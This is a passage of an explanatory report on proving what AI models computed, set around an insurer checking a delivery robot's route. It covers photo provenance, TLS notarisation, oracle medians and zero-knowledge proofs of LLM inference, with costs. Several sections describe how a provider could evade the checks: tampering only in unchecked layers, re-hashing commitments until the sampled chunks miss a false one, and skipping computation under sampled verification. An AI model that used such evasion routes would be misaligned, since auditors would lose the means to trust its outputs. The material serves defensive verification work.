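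Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, but the available validation tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. Horshack's images failed validation only when he forced the check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025 and reports that an Adobe tool still showed the signature as valid afterwards. Another tool showed it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes the check optional to protect privacy, because looking up a certificate online can reveal which one the viewer is interested in. It also forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates, although the researchers say such lists would protect privacy better.

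Their other findings affect the two details a parcel customer most needs, the place and the time. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the location in a part of the file that the signature did not cover, so the researchers could change it without the validator detecting the change. They could also replace the trusted timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. Version 2.3 of the standard included some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

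Anchoring would partly fix this. If the company includes the hash of the complete photograph file in its midnight tree, it can still change the location or timestamp unnoticed before midnight, but not afterward.

Apple (2026) took a stricter approach with Reference Image, an optional camera mode introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Apple argues that if a photograph is signed after software has processed it, an attacker can inject false pixels into the data coming from the sensor or take over the operating system. In the new mode, the sensor signs the raw pixels immediately, and its own firmware cannot alter them. Gregory (2026) reports in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its key on the factory line and that Apple certifies only the public half. Apple's servers later turn the raw data into a viewable picture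 and sign the result.

The phone also uses signed timestamps to show when the photograph was taken. It fetches one about every 15 minutes and attaches the latest to the photograph, then fetches another after the capture. A photograph of a handover at 14:31 might therefore be shown to date from between 14:20 and 14:32. The earlier timestamp shows that the capture came after it, just as a recent block's hash shows that a log entry was written after that block.

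A camera sensor will sign an image of anything in front of it, including a screen that shows a fake doorstep. Gregory, who helped develop early tools for verified photography and was briefed by Apple, notes that Apple's white paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for this trick. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* offers a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. Giving the worn wheel sensor its own key would not help, because the sensor would still sign its reading of 5 km/h.

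### Proving what a website sent

The robot's route also depends on the city's web page of road closures. If the robot drives into a closed street, the company may want to prove that the page listed the street as open at 14:04. Anyone can fake a screenshot, and the company could also fake a saved copy of the connection. Browsers and websites communicate through a protocol called TLS, in which both sides agree on secret keys at the start of a session. The website uses those keys to authenticate its messages, but the browser has them too and could have written the same messages itself. TLS assures the user that the data came from the website but adds no signature that would convince anyone else (TLSNotary, 2025).

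TLSNotary adds a third party, often called a notary, to the connection. The company and the notary each hold part of the session's secrets, so neither can forge the page alone. They communicate with the website through multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets them calculate with their combined secrets without revealing them to each other. The notary signs the record of the session, and the company can then reveal the line about Mill Street and hide the rest. According to Ethereum IPTF, which describes the design for institutions, a smart contract can check a zero-knowledge proof about the signed record. The website doesn't have to change anything or give permission, an aim that *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) emphasises.

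The company and the notary together hold all the keys, so if they cooperate, they can invent any page. The insurer should therefore act as the notary or choose one that it trusts. The method also proves only what the page contained, so the company's proof would still be valid if a city employee had forgotten to list a closure.

It also uses a lot of data. TLSNotary expected an upgrade planned for 2025 to require about 25 MB of uploads per session, plus an amount that depends on how much data is exchanged, which is a burden for a robot on a mobile connection. The protocol supported TLS 1.2, and there were no immediate plans to support the newer version 1.3. Ethereum IPTF adds that nobody has yet worked out how to combine current designs with connections that resist quantum computers.

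In a variant that needs less computation, the notary relays the encrypted traffic and stores a copy, and the company later proves what the copy contains. This fails if the company can secretly intercept the traffic between the notary and the website. Having the city sign its list of closures would be even simpler, but most websites don't offer signed data.

### Combining several oracles

Suppose a smart contract waives the penalty for a late delivery if the wind exceeded 60 km/h. One weather service could make a mistake or take a bribe, so the contract collects signed reports from seven and uses the median, which is the fourth-highest wind speed.

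If all seven services are honest, the reports are 38, 39, 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44, and the median is 41. An average would be easy to manipulate, because a single report of 1,000 would raise it to about 178. If the services that measured 38, 39 and 40 all report 1,000 instead, the order becomes 41, 42, 43, 44, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, and the median rises only to 44. A fourth false report would make the median 1,000, or any other number the four services agreed on. In general, with 2f + 1 reports, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest reports if f are false, but f + 1 false reports can move it anywhere.

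Three dishonest services can still change the outcome in a close case. If the limit were 43 km/h instead of 60, moving the median from 41 to 44 would waive the penalty. If two honest services are offline and the contract proceeds with five reports, the three dishonest services can set the median to any value. If the contract requires all seven reports, a single service can block the decision by not reporting.

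The count also holds only if the reports come from separate sources. If four of the services resell readings from the same weather station, their reports are identical. Wherever they fall in the order, one of them is in fourth place, so whoever controls the station controls the median.

Shared dependencies have just as large an effect on accidental errors. If each of seven independent sources is wrong 5% of the time, four or more will be wrong in the same round only about once in 5,200 rounds. If four of the seven get their data from the same station, the median will be wrong once in 20 rounds. Shared software or a shared hosting company can cause similar joint failures.

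Many designs require each oracle to deposit money, which it loses if it makes a false report. This discourages cheating only if there is a way to prove to the contract later that a report was false, so the problem of checking reports against the facts remains. Combining reports from several oracles also requires a fact that several of them can observe. Several services can measure the wind, but only the delivery robot can report that it reached a customer's door, unless others nearby can act as oracles for it.

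### Fixing a dataset before use

Some inputs are collections, such as the 10,000 street images the company uses to test its route model. The company can arrange them in a Merkle tree and post the root before the test, so that it cannot later quietly remove the images on which the model did badly. Developers can commit to training data in the same way.

The root does not show that the images are genuine, correctly labelled or typical of the town. The company could pick easy streets before posting the root. It could also post roots for twenty collections and mention only the one with the best score, unless a contract accepts only one root per test.

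An auditor can check the contents by sampling. If 1% of the labels are false, the probability that 300 random picks include at least one false label is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The auditor needs an independent way to check each label, such as a visit to the street. The auditor must also choose the sample after the root is on the ledger, because a company that knew the sample in advance could pass the audit by correcting only those 300 labels.

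## How a cryptographic proof of a model's output is built

Even if the insurer accepts the recorded camera image and destination as genuine, it has no evidence that the company's March model chose Mill Street. A cryptographic proof lets the company (the prover) convince the insurer (the verifier) that the model did so, without handing over the weights. The proof is a file that the insurer checks against the input, the output and the commitment to the model.

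Most recent work deals with language models. Their outputs are harder to prove than a route model's because they are generated one token at a time, but the proofs use the same building blocks.

### The statement

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, spells out what such a proof has to cover. The statement refers to five public items:

- a commitment to the weights
- the decoding policy, which fixes how randomly the model picks tokens, the maximum length and the tokens that end an answer
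- the prompt
- the answer
- a random number that the customer chose

The claim is that the committed model, given this prompt, this policy and randomness derived from the customer's number, produces exactly this answer and stops where the policy requires.

Each item prevents one kind of cheating. Without the stopping rule, a company could cut an answer short, because the model did produce the part that remains. Without the customer's number, the company could try different random choices until it liked the result. The prompt must include any hidden instructions the company puts before the customer's words, so in Sable the customer must see them. Song instead has the company commit to them in advance, which keeps them secret.

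Song describes the proof as evidence that the provider holds a record of a valid computation. The proof does not show which machine did the work, or when. Producing the record later takes at least as much work as running the model honestly, so a provider gains nothing by delaying.

### Turning the model into whole numbers

Proof systems do arithmetic in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, with each result replaced by its remainder after division by p. If p is 101, for example, 60 + 50 is 9 and −3 is 98.

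Models normally use floating-point numbers, which a chip rounds after almost every step, so the result can depend on the order in which the chip adds them. The company therefore has to define a version of its model that uses only integers. A weight of 0.37 might become 95, and a later step would divide by 256. In Sable all the weights are integers from −127 to 127.

Totals also have to stay small enough not to wrap round. Modulo 101, a true total of 150 is indistinguishable from 49, and a dishonest company could exploit that. Sable uses the prime 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion. The largest possible total in its matrix products is about 529 million (32,768 products of at most 127 × 127 each), so it fits. Many other systems use primes of about 255 bits, which leave far more room but make each operation slower.

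The company runs the integer model on the prompt and keeps every intermediate result. The proof covers this run, and it applies to the original floating-point model only as far as the two models agree. When Solberg converted a model with 32 billion weights, the integer version gave the highest probability to the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Lim and Yong (2026) measured just under 85% for a much smaller model in *Seal, Then Sample*. Their first conversion produced nonsense because it kept too few digits in the values passed between layers, but a proof of that output would have been just as valid.

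Agreement on individual tokens may exaggerate how much quality a model loses when it is converted to integers. On two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, Solberg's integer versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model to customers. Song objects that commercial services run floating-point models and won't change them to suit a proof. Song instead proposes checking samples of the floating-point computation within set tolerances.

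### Sum-check on a small matrix product

Nearly all the work in a model is matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer multiplies its input A by its weights B, and the company claims that the result is C:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]

B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

Each inner bracket is a row. The top left entry of C is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. All the arithmetic below is modulo 101.

The insurer could recompute C with eight multiplications, but two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns would take about a billion. The sum-check protocol reduces the whole product to a calculation at one random point. To use it, both sides turn each table into a formula. If they number the rows and columns 0 and 1, the formulas are:

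A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

B(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z

C(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz

A(1, 0) is 3, for instance, which is the entry in row 1 and column 0 of A. Mathematicians call these formulas multilinear extensions. They match the tables when the variables are 0 or 1, but they also have values at points such as x = 2, where the table has no entry. The rule for multiplying matrices becomes

C(x, z) = A(x, 0)B(0, z) + A(x, 1)B(1, z)

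and it holds for every x and z, not only for 0 and 1. The check then takes four steps:

1. The insurer picks x = 2 and z = 3 at random. According to the company's C, the value there is 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100.
2. The company sends the polynomial g(y) = A(2, y)B(y, 3) = (5 + y)(8 + 2y), written out as 40 + 18y + 2y².
3. The insurer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The insurer picks another random number, y = 7, and checks g(7) against the original matrices. The polynomial gives 264, which is 62 modulo 101. A(2, 7) × B(7, 3) is 12 × 22, also 264, so the insurer accepts.

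Suppose the company changes the last entry of C from 50 to 51. The formula for C becomes 19 + 24x + 3z + 5xz, and its value at x = 2, z = 3 is 106, or 5 modulo 101. The values of the true g at 0 and 1 still add up to 100, so g fails step 3. The company could instead send a false polynomial, such as 40 + 23y + 3y². Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 66, which add up to 106, so it passes step 3. But at y = 7 it gives 45 instead of 62, so it fails step 4.

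The company can still escape detection by luck. The false formula for C differs from the true one by xz, so the change goes unnoticed if x or z is 0, which is the case for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs, or about 2%. Otherwise the company needs a false polynomial that agrees with g at the insurer's choice of y. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points (here 0 and 96), so the chance of this is at most 2 in 101. Altogether, the altered entry goes undetected at most about 3.9% of the time.

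For larger matrices, both sides write the row and column numbers in binary and use one variable per digit. If A has 1,024 columns, y becomes ten digits, and the protocol has one round for each. In each round, the company sends a quadratic in one digit. The insurer checks that the quadratic's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, picks a random value for that digit, and uses the quadratic's value there as the next claim. After the last round, the insurer has only one value of A and one of B left to check.

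When each of n rounds uses a polynomial of degree d, a false claim survives all of them with probability at most nd/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field from which the insurer picks. Solberg uses an extended field of about 2¹²⁴ elements for these picks. A product with 8,192 shared columns needs 13 rounds of quadratic polynomials, so the probability is below one in 10³⁵.

This part of a proof takes little extra computation. Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* teaches a version for matrix products that the computer scientist Justin Thaler published in 2013. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices took 2.17 seconds, and proving the result took the prover another 0.03 seconds and required 264 bytes of messages.

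### From one layer to the whole model

In the example, the insurer computed A(2, 7) and B(7, 3) from the matrices. With a real model, the insurer has neither matrix, because B contains the secret weights and A is the output of the previous layer.

The company uses a polynomial commitment for B, which fixes the whole formula in advance and later lets the company reveal its value at a single point, with evidence that the value is right. If the March commitment is a polynomial commitment, the insurer can confirm that B(7, 3) = 22 without seeing B. An ordinary hash of the weights would identify the model but would not allow this check. Sable's version puts an error-correcting encoding of the weights into Merkle trees, while other systems use elliptic curves.

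For A, the company has to prove the claim A(2, 7) = 12. Since A is the output of an earlier step, another sum-check reduces that claim to one about that step's input. The proof continues backwards from the model's answer until it reaches a claim about the prompt, which the insurer can check directly.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) lists three checks for each matrix product: that the input is the previous step's output, that the multiplication is correct, and that the weights are the committed ones. Without the last check, a company could multiply correctly but use the weights of a cheaper model.

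### Lookup tables for the other operations

Field arithmetic consists of additions and multiplications, but a neural network also needs other operations. Some activation functions replace negative numbers with zero. Normalisation divides a list of numbers by their typical size. Softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1.

Even replacing negative numbers with zero is hard to do with a polynomial. Modulo 101, the numbers from 51 to 100 stand for −50 to −1, so the function has to return zero for these 50 numbers and for 0. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has at most as many zeros as its degree, so this one would need a degree of at least 51. In Sable's field, the degree would exceed a billion. Sum-check works well only with low degrees, because the size of the messages and a cheating prover's chance of success both grow with the degree. Splitting every number into binary digits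 avoids the high degree but creates many more values to prove. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) reports that functions of this kind often account for most of the proving work unless the prover uses lookups.

A lookup table lists a function's permitted inputs with their correct outputs. The company and the verifier agree on the table in advance, and the company proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table. The verifier must check any table the company supplies, because whoever writes the table determines which outputs count as correct.

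In softmax, for example, three candidate tokens might have scores of 6, 5 and 4. Sable's method, slightly simplified here, subtracts each score from the highest, which gives 0, 1 and 2. It then looks up 1,024 × e⁻ᵗ for each difference t and finds 1,024, 377 and 139. It divides each of these by their total, 1,540, with the help of another table. The resulting shares are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, the same as the exact ones to one decimal place.

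Normalisation needs a square root, which is hard to compute in a field but easy to check. For example, the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6 add up to 86, which is 4 × 21 with 2 left over. In Yunxiao Wang's version, the company adds 1 to the 21, which prevents a later division by zero, and supplies 4 as the rounded-down root of 22. The proof then has to establish that 4² ≤ 22 < 5². A comparison like this can also be done as a lookup in a table of permitted differences.

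Sable and several other systems prove their lookups with a method called LogUp. Let the aᵢ be the values the company looked up, and let m(v) be the number of times it used the table entry v. Then

Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

where the left side adds over all the lookups and the right side over the table. The insurer picks Z at random after the company has committed to its lookups and counts. If the table contains 1, 2 and 3 and the company looked up 2, 2 and 3, both sides are 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3). If it looked up 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no choice of counts could match that except at a few unlucky values of Z. To look up pairs, both sides merge each input and output into one number with another random multiplier. Further sum-checks prove the two totals.

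LogUp can miss a false value when the field is small. If the company uses a false value a exactly p times, where p is the field's prime, it adds p/(Z − a) to the sum. This term is 0 modulo p, so the check doesn't detect the false value. This could happen with a prime of about 2.1 billion, because Solberg's 32-billion-weight model needs about 700 billion lookups to process a text of 16,384 tokens. Sable therefore proves the lookups in batches of at most 2³⁰, about half of p.

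Tables introduce rounding errors, but these can be tiny. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 rows, which changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by less than 0.01%. Replacing the tables with polynomials raised perplexity by more than 100%, but Wang acknowledges that this comparison favors the tables because the polynomials weren't tuned to the model. Systems designed around polynomials lose only 0.05% to 0.5%.

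### From a conversation to a file

So far the insurer has sent random numbers and the company has answered. A recording of this exchange would not convince the city, because the insurer and the company could have agreed on the numbers beforehand. If the company had known that x would be 0, it could have changed the 50 to 51 without risking detection.

The Fiat–Shamir transform, published in 1986, replaces the insurer's choices with hashes. In the small example, the company would hash its commitments to A and B together with C to obtain x and z. It would then hash all of that together with the coefficients 40, 18 and 2 to obtain y. The company can't design a false polynomial around a known y, because any change to the polynomial also changes y. The finished proof is a single file that anyone can check at any time.

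To verify the proof, the insurer gets the model's commitment from the ledger and recomputes the hashes to obtain the same random numbers. It then repeats the small checks in each round and confirms that the values the company revealed match its commitments.

The transform also lets the company make repeated attempts to cheat in private. It can make a small change, compute the new hashes, and try again until it gets numbers that let it cheat undetected. With a 3.9% chance each time, cheating in the small example would take about 26 attempts on average. If each attempt has at most a probability ε of succeeding, the probability that any of Q attempts succeeds is at most about Qε. Solberg calculates ε as 2⁻¹⁰³, so even 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than one chance in 500 billion of succeeding.

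### What stays hidden

The sum-check protocol alone is neither zero-knowledge nor short enough for general use, so researchers combine it with commitments to get both properties (ZKProof, 2020). In the example, the polynomial g depends on A and B, so a verifier who collects enough of the protocol's messages can start to solve for the weights.

Sable's current design reveals randomly chosen parts of the encoded weights in each proof, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all of them. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

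To hide the weights, the company can send commitments to the coefficients instead of the coefficients, then prove that the committed values would pass the insurer's checks. Benno and colleagues do this with Pedersen commitments. They also blend the real values with a random set that passes the same checks, so the blended values the verifier sees reveal nothing about the real ones.

NanoZK hides the weights and all intermediate results from the insurer. It can also hide the input from the insurer, who then sees only a commitment to it, but the company that runs the model still sees the prompt. The commitment to the model and the output are public. The number of layers is also public, because each layer has its own proofs. Song wants to keep that number secret too.

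### Proving a long answer

Proving a 300-token answer step by step would mean proving 300 runs of the model and how each one feeds into the next. According to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), this requires either a computation that grows with the square of the text's length or computationally demanding proofs of memory reads and writes.

DeepProve certifies the finished text instead. The company generates the answer as usual, and the proof then covers one run over the prompt and answer together. Each position in such a model depends only on the tokens up to that point, so this single run gives the same scores as the original 300 runs. If the model always picks the most likely token, the proof must show that each token of the answer had the highest score at the position before it. With a 500-token prompt, the run covers 799 positions, because it doesn't need to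 include the last token. Sable takes the same approach for randomly sampled answers but checks each random draw. *VeriLLM* (2025) applies the shortcut to checkers who simply rerun the model.

DeepProve uses sum-checks and lookups for every operation in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and in Google's Gemma 3. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already proved GPT-2 inference, but Gailly and colleagues describe it as a partial implementation for a single token.

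In NanoZK, the company makes a separate proof for the step that turns tokens into numbers, for each layer, and for the final step that produces the scores. The proofs use Halo2, an existing proof system, instead of sum-check. The proof for layer 5 refers to three public commitments: to the whole model's weights, to the layer's input and to its output. It shows that applying the committed weights to that input gives that output. The proof for layer 6 uses layer 5's output commitment as its input commitment, so the company can't change the values between the two layers. A hash chain like the one in the robot's log fixes the order of these commitments. The verifier computes the chain's hashes outside the proofs because each hash would add about 25,000 constraints to a proof.

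Separate proofs for each layer need less memory at a time, and many machines can produce them in parallel. An auditor can also check a single suspicious layer later. So far, Wang has measured complete layers only up to a sixth of GPT-2's width.

The two approaches can be combined, since DeepProve deals with the length of the text and NanoZK with the depth of the model. Wang describes NanoZK as covering one run of the model, which could be DeepProve's run over the finished text. Lim and Yong built a system on DeepProve's code that also divides the model into chunks, with a commitment at every boundary.

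### Checking only some of the layers

Dividing the model lets a company save money by proving only some of the layers, but Wang states that tampering confined to unchecked layers goes undetected. Suppose the company commits to the output of all 12 layers but proves only six. If layer 9 is not among the six and the company replaces it with an approximation that takes less computation, every check still succeeds. The hash chain is intact and the six proofs are valid, because layer 10 did process the layer 9 output that the company committed to.

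A small sample can easily miss a fault. Lim and Yong divided a model with 70 billion weights into 163 chunks and proved the first, the last and three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 were false, the sample would have a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of including it. An even chance of finding the same fault would require 37 independent audits.

Cheating that saves a lot of money is easier to catch. If 80 of the 161 chunks were false, three random checks would find at least one about 87% of the time. A company that secretly ran a smaller model would probably get most of the chunks wrong. But a company that only wants to change the answer can alter the values at one point in the model and run everything else honestly, which saves nothing but leaves only one false chunk. Song's sampling system has a similar limit. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half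 of the computation for every response without failing the check.

Wang suggests checking the layers in which errors affect the output most. Checking half the layers this way covered 9.6 percentage points more of the model's total sensitivity than checking a random half. But a company that can predict the selection will cheat in the other layers, so the auditor has to keep the selection method secret.

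The auditor also has to wait until the company has committed to every boundary before choosing which chunks to check. Wang recommends using Fiat–Shamir to derive the choice from the commitments, but Lim and Yong's results suggest that this is unsafe for small samples. The company can keep changing a commitment until the hash doesn't select the false chunk. Each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop with GPT-2. If half the layers are checked, a company hiding one false layer would need two attempts on average.

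Lim and Yong therefore want the randomness to come from outside the company, such as from the auditor or a public source, and want a service that accepts only one set of commitments per request. A ledger could provide both. The company would post its commitments to a smart contract that rejects a second set for the same request, and the hash of a later block would select the chunks, as long as the company has no influence over who produces that block.

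## What cryptographic proofs cost and where they can fail

A full proof takes far more computation than producing the answer it covers, so proving only some of a model's layers is tempting. That gap has narrowed quickly. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens. In November 2026, Solberg reported that Sable could prove a run of a model two and a half times as large, on twice as many tokens, in 92.5 seconds.

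### Proving time

Two other recent systems come from companies. Three mathematicians founded the Israeli start-up Attestable in 2025, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* examines the early results that Attestable published in August 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype from the company's Frontier Red Team and outside cryptographers.

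| System | Model | Hardware | Text length | Numbers in the proof | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | One A100 graphics processor (GPU) | 2,048 tokens | Integers | 803 s (2.6 tokens/s) |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 16 CPU cores | Not stated | Integers | 21.8 s |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 GPU | 16K tokens | 8-bit integers in matrix products, floating point elsewhere | 53 tokens/s |
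| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | Integers, from 4-bit weights | 110 tokens/s |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 16,384 tokens | 8-bit integers in matrix products, wider integers elsewhere | 398 s (41 tokens/s) |

These speeds are calculated from all the tokens a proof covers, including those in the prompt, so they do not measure how fast a model could generate text with proofs attached.

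To compare systems, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of weights and the number of tokens. This gives 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token for zkLLM and between 0.48 and 0.75 for Sable. FlashProve takes 0.56, counting only the roughly 16 billion weights that Llama 4 Maverick uses for any one token. Attestable takes about 0.61 for one text of 16K tokens and 0.42 for four texts of 4K, compared with 0.75 and 0.48 for Sable at the same lengths. Solberg's cost model treats the two GPUs as about equally fast. The results for Sable, FlashProve and Attestable come from separate teams and are within a factor of two of one another, which is better evidence than any single team's benchmark.

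Better methods account for only part of the improvement since zkLLM. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100, and they run at a higher clock speed. Unlike zkLLM and FlashProve, Sable also skips the work of hiding the weights.

The GPT-2 results can be compared only with each other. Gailly and colleagues report that DeepProve proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, again with integer versions of the models. When several machines share the work, it proves up to 1,855 a minute. zkGPT, from Qu and colleagues, took 21.8 seconds for GPT-2. If that was for a single token, DeepProve is about 63 times faster at 174 tokens a minute.

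FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second can also mislead, because by default each proof checks only one new token, the one that follows a context of up to 1,024 tokens. A batch of 24 proofs takes 223 seconds, so the prover checks one new token every 9.3 seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but its rule is looser than requiring each token to be the most likely one. The system cannot check random sampling, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) notes.

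Proving is still much slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own integer engine, and about 90 times as long as a standard engine using 8-bit floating point. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used engine. At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, a Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384. An insurer can easily afford that for one disputed trip, but a company that proved every answer would multiply its computing bill.

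Older estimates of the overhead are less reliable. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) puts it at around 1,000 times for a small network. But noze points out that the paper's own timings, 0.008 seconds to run the network and 0.6 seconds to prove the run, differ only by a factor of 75.

### Memory, and the work of checking

For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable's prover commits to about 640 billion numbers, or roughly 2.5 terabytes. No GPU can hold that much, so the prover works through one layer at a time and recomputes intermediate results when it needs them again. Memory use then peaks at 72 GiB on the GPU and 175 GiB on the host machine. When Solberg tried a text of 32K tokens, the GPU ran out of memory.

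FlashProve needs an 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of host memory. It is faster when it proves many requests together, but memory limits the size of the batch. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports 17 tokens a second for a single request, 111 for a batch of 24 and 123 for a batch of 64, though the largest batch is unreliable on an 80 GB card. Before the first request, the prover takes 39 minutes to commit to the model's weights. The commitment can hide the weights for only about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one.

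Checking a proof takes much less work than generating one and doesn't require a GPU. DeepProve's verifier takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. FlashProve's takes 21 seconds on one processor thread, and 24 threads only reduce this to 17. These times are fine for an auditor, but a customer with a phone would not want to download 19 MB and wait 20 seconds for every answer.

### Posting a proof on a blockchain

If the insurer checks the proof, the company can post the proof's 32-byte hash and send the file separately. If a smart contract must release a payment only after a valid proof, it has to receive the proof and run the verifier itself.

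Since May 2025, each non-zero byte of data in an Ethereum transaction has cost at least 40 gas. At that rate, a block of 60 million gas can hold about 1.5 MB, and the limit on a single transaction allows about 420 kB.

| System | Proof size | Time to check | Gas just to post the proof | Full blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable | 4.35–7.92 MiB | 0.16–0.65 s | 182–332 million | 3–5.5 |
| FlashProve | 18.78 MB | 17–21 s | 751 million | 12.5 |
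| Sable, with Qwen2.5 | 135–346 MiB | 19–40 s on one CPU core | 5.7–14.5 billion | 94–242 |

Posting the smallest of these proofs would take 11 transactions and cost about $550 at the illustrative prices used earlier. The contract would then have to check it, and Sable's verifier computes at least 4.2 million hashes. Even at 42 gas each, the price of Ethereum's standard built-in hash for 64 bytes, the hashes would fill almost three more blocks.

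Ethereum also sells cheaper temporary space in units called blobs, but a contract cannot read a blob's contents directly, and the network deletes blobs after about 18 days. Outside checkers can therefore read a proof stored in a blob, but a contract can't run an ordinary verifier on it.

The usual solution is to wrap the proof in a smaller one. The company runs the verifier on its own machine, then proves that it has a proof the verifier accepts. Running the verifier takes far less computation than running the model, so the second proof is easier to make and can be much shorter. The company can repeat this step and finish with a proof system such as Groth16, whose proofs are a few hundred bytes long. A contract can check a Groth16 proof for roughly 250,000 gas, or about 75 cents at the same prices.

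Solberg has built only part of such a wrapper for Sable. Proving the verifier's hashes would add about 6% to the proving time, and Solberg estimates from a model that the whole first wrapping layer would add about 10%. Solberg could make that estimate only after reducing the number of hashes from 17.8 million.

A wrapper also adds new assumptions. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions, but Groth16 uses elliptic curves, and on Ethereum the usual choice has been BN254, the curve that the Ethereum Foundation now considers insecure. Groth16 also needs public parameters that someone derives from secret random numbers. An attacker who could compute discrete logarithms on the curve could recover those numbers and forge a wrapper with no valid proof inside. The contract would accept it, because it checks only the wrapper. Developers could switch to BLS12-381, the curve that Ethereum's base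 layer uses. Contracts have had built-in support for it since May 2025, and a Groth16 check costs about the same on it.

### The model in the proof and the model customers use

Customers learn little from a valid proof of an integer model if the company serves them the floating-point original. Solberg measured how far the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B differ, and included two 8-bit formats that companies already use to save money. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems.

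| Version of the model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Same next token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit floating point | 5.15 | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 5.19 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Ordinary 8-bit integers | 5.23 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer version | 5.58 | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Sable's version loses more than the ordinary 8-bit formats, but not enough to make it useless. Most of the loss could be hard to recover. Storing two sets of attention values in 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the perplexity gap but also produced scores far too large for Sable's lookup table, so Sable cannot currently prove that version. On another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Solberg divided a scaling factor differently between the two sets, which removed 53% of the gap without slowing the proof.

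Even a small difference can prevent an honest company from proving an answer it has already sent. FlashProve's integer model picks a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if a disagreement were equally likely at every position, the chance of both models writing the same 100 tokens would be less than one in a thousand. Disagreements are more common where two tokens are almost tied, so some answers would be much more likely to match than others. Song points out that failed proofs also leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden values. Someone who sends enough requests can learn about those values from the pattern of failures.

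Serving the integer model avoids these failures but is somewhat slower. Solberg's engine generates text about as fast as a standard one but takes 1.3 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt, compared with 0.46 seconds for the standard engine. Attestable stays closer to the original model by proving the non-linear steps in floating point, but it still converts the inputs of matrix products to 8-bit integers.

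Song's sampled checks of the floating-point model are slow for now. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds on a recent GPU with 153 samples. Song's standard setting needs 315 samples to catch a provider that does half of the work wrongly. Catching one that does only a tenth wrongly requires 2,073 samples, and proving takes about 6.6 times as long.

A provider could also design a cheat to get around the checks. Song estimates that setting everything the model has computed about the earlier text to zero at an early layer could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, while only about 4% of the checked work would count as wrong. Song considers this too exotic to defend against fully. That may be a reasonable judgment about a company trying to save money, but not about one that an auditor already suspects.

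### How a verifier can accept a false statement

Researchers calculate error probabilities, such as Solberg's 2⁻¹⁰³, for a protocol as written and under stated assumptions. Mistakes in turning the model into equations, in the verifier's code or in the use of hashes can make a false proof easy to produce.

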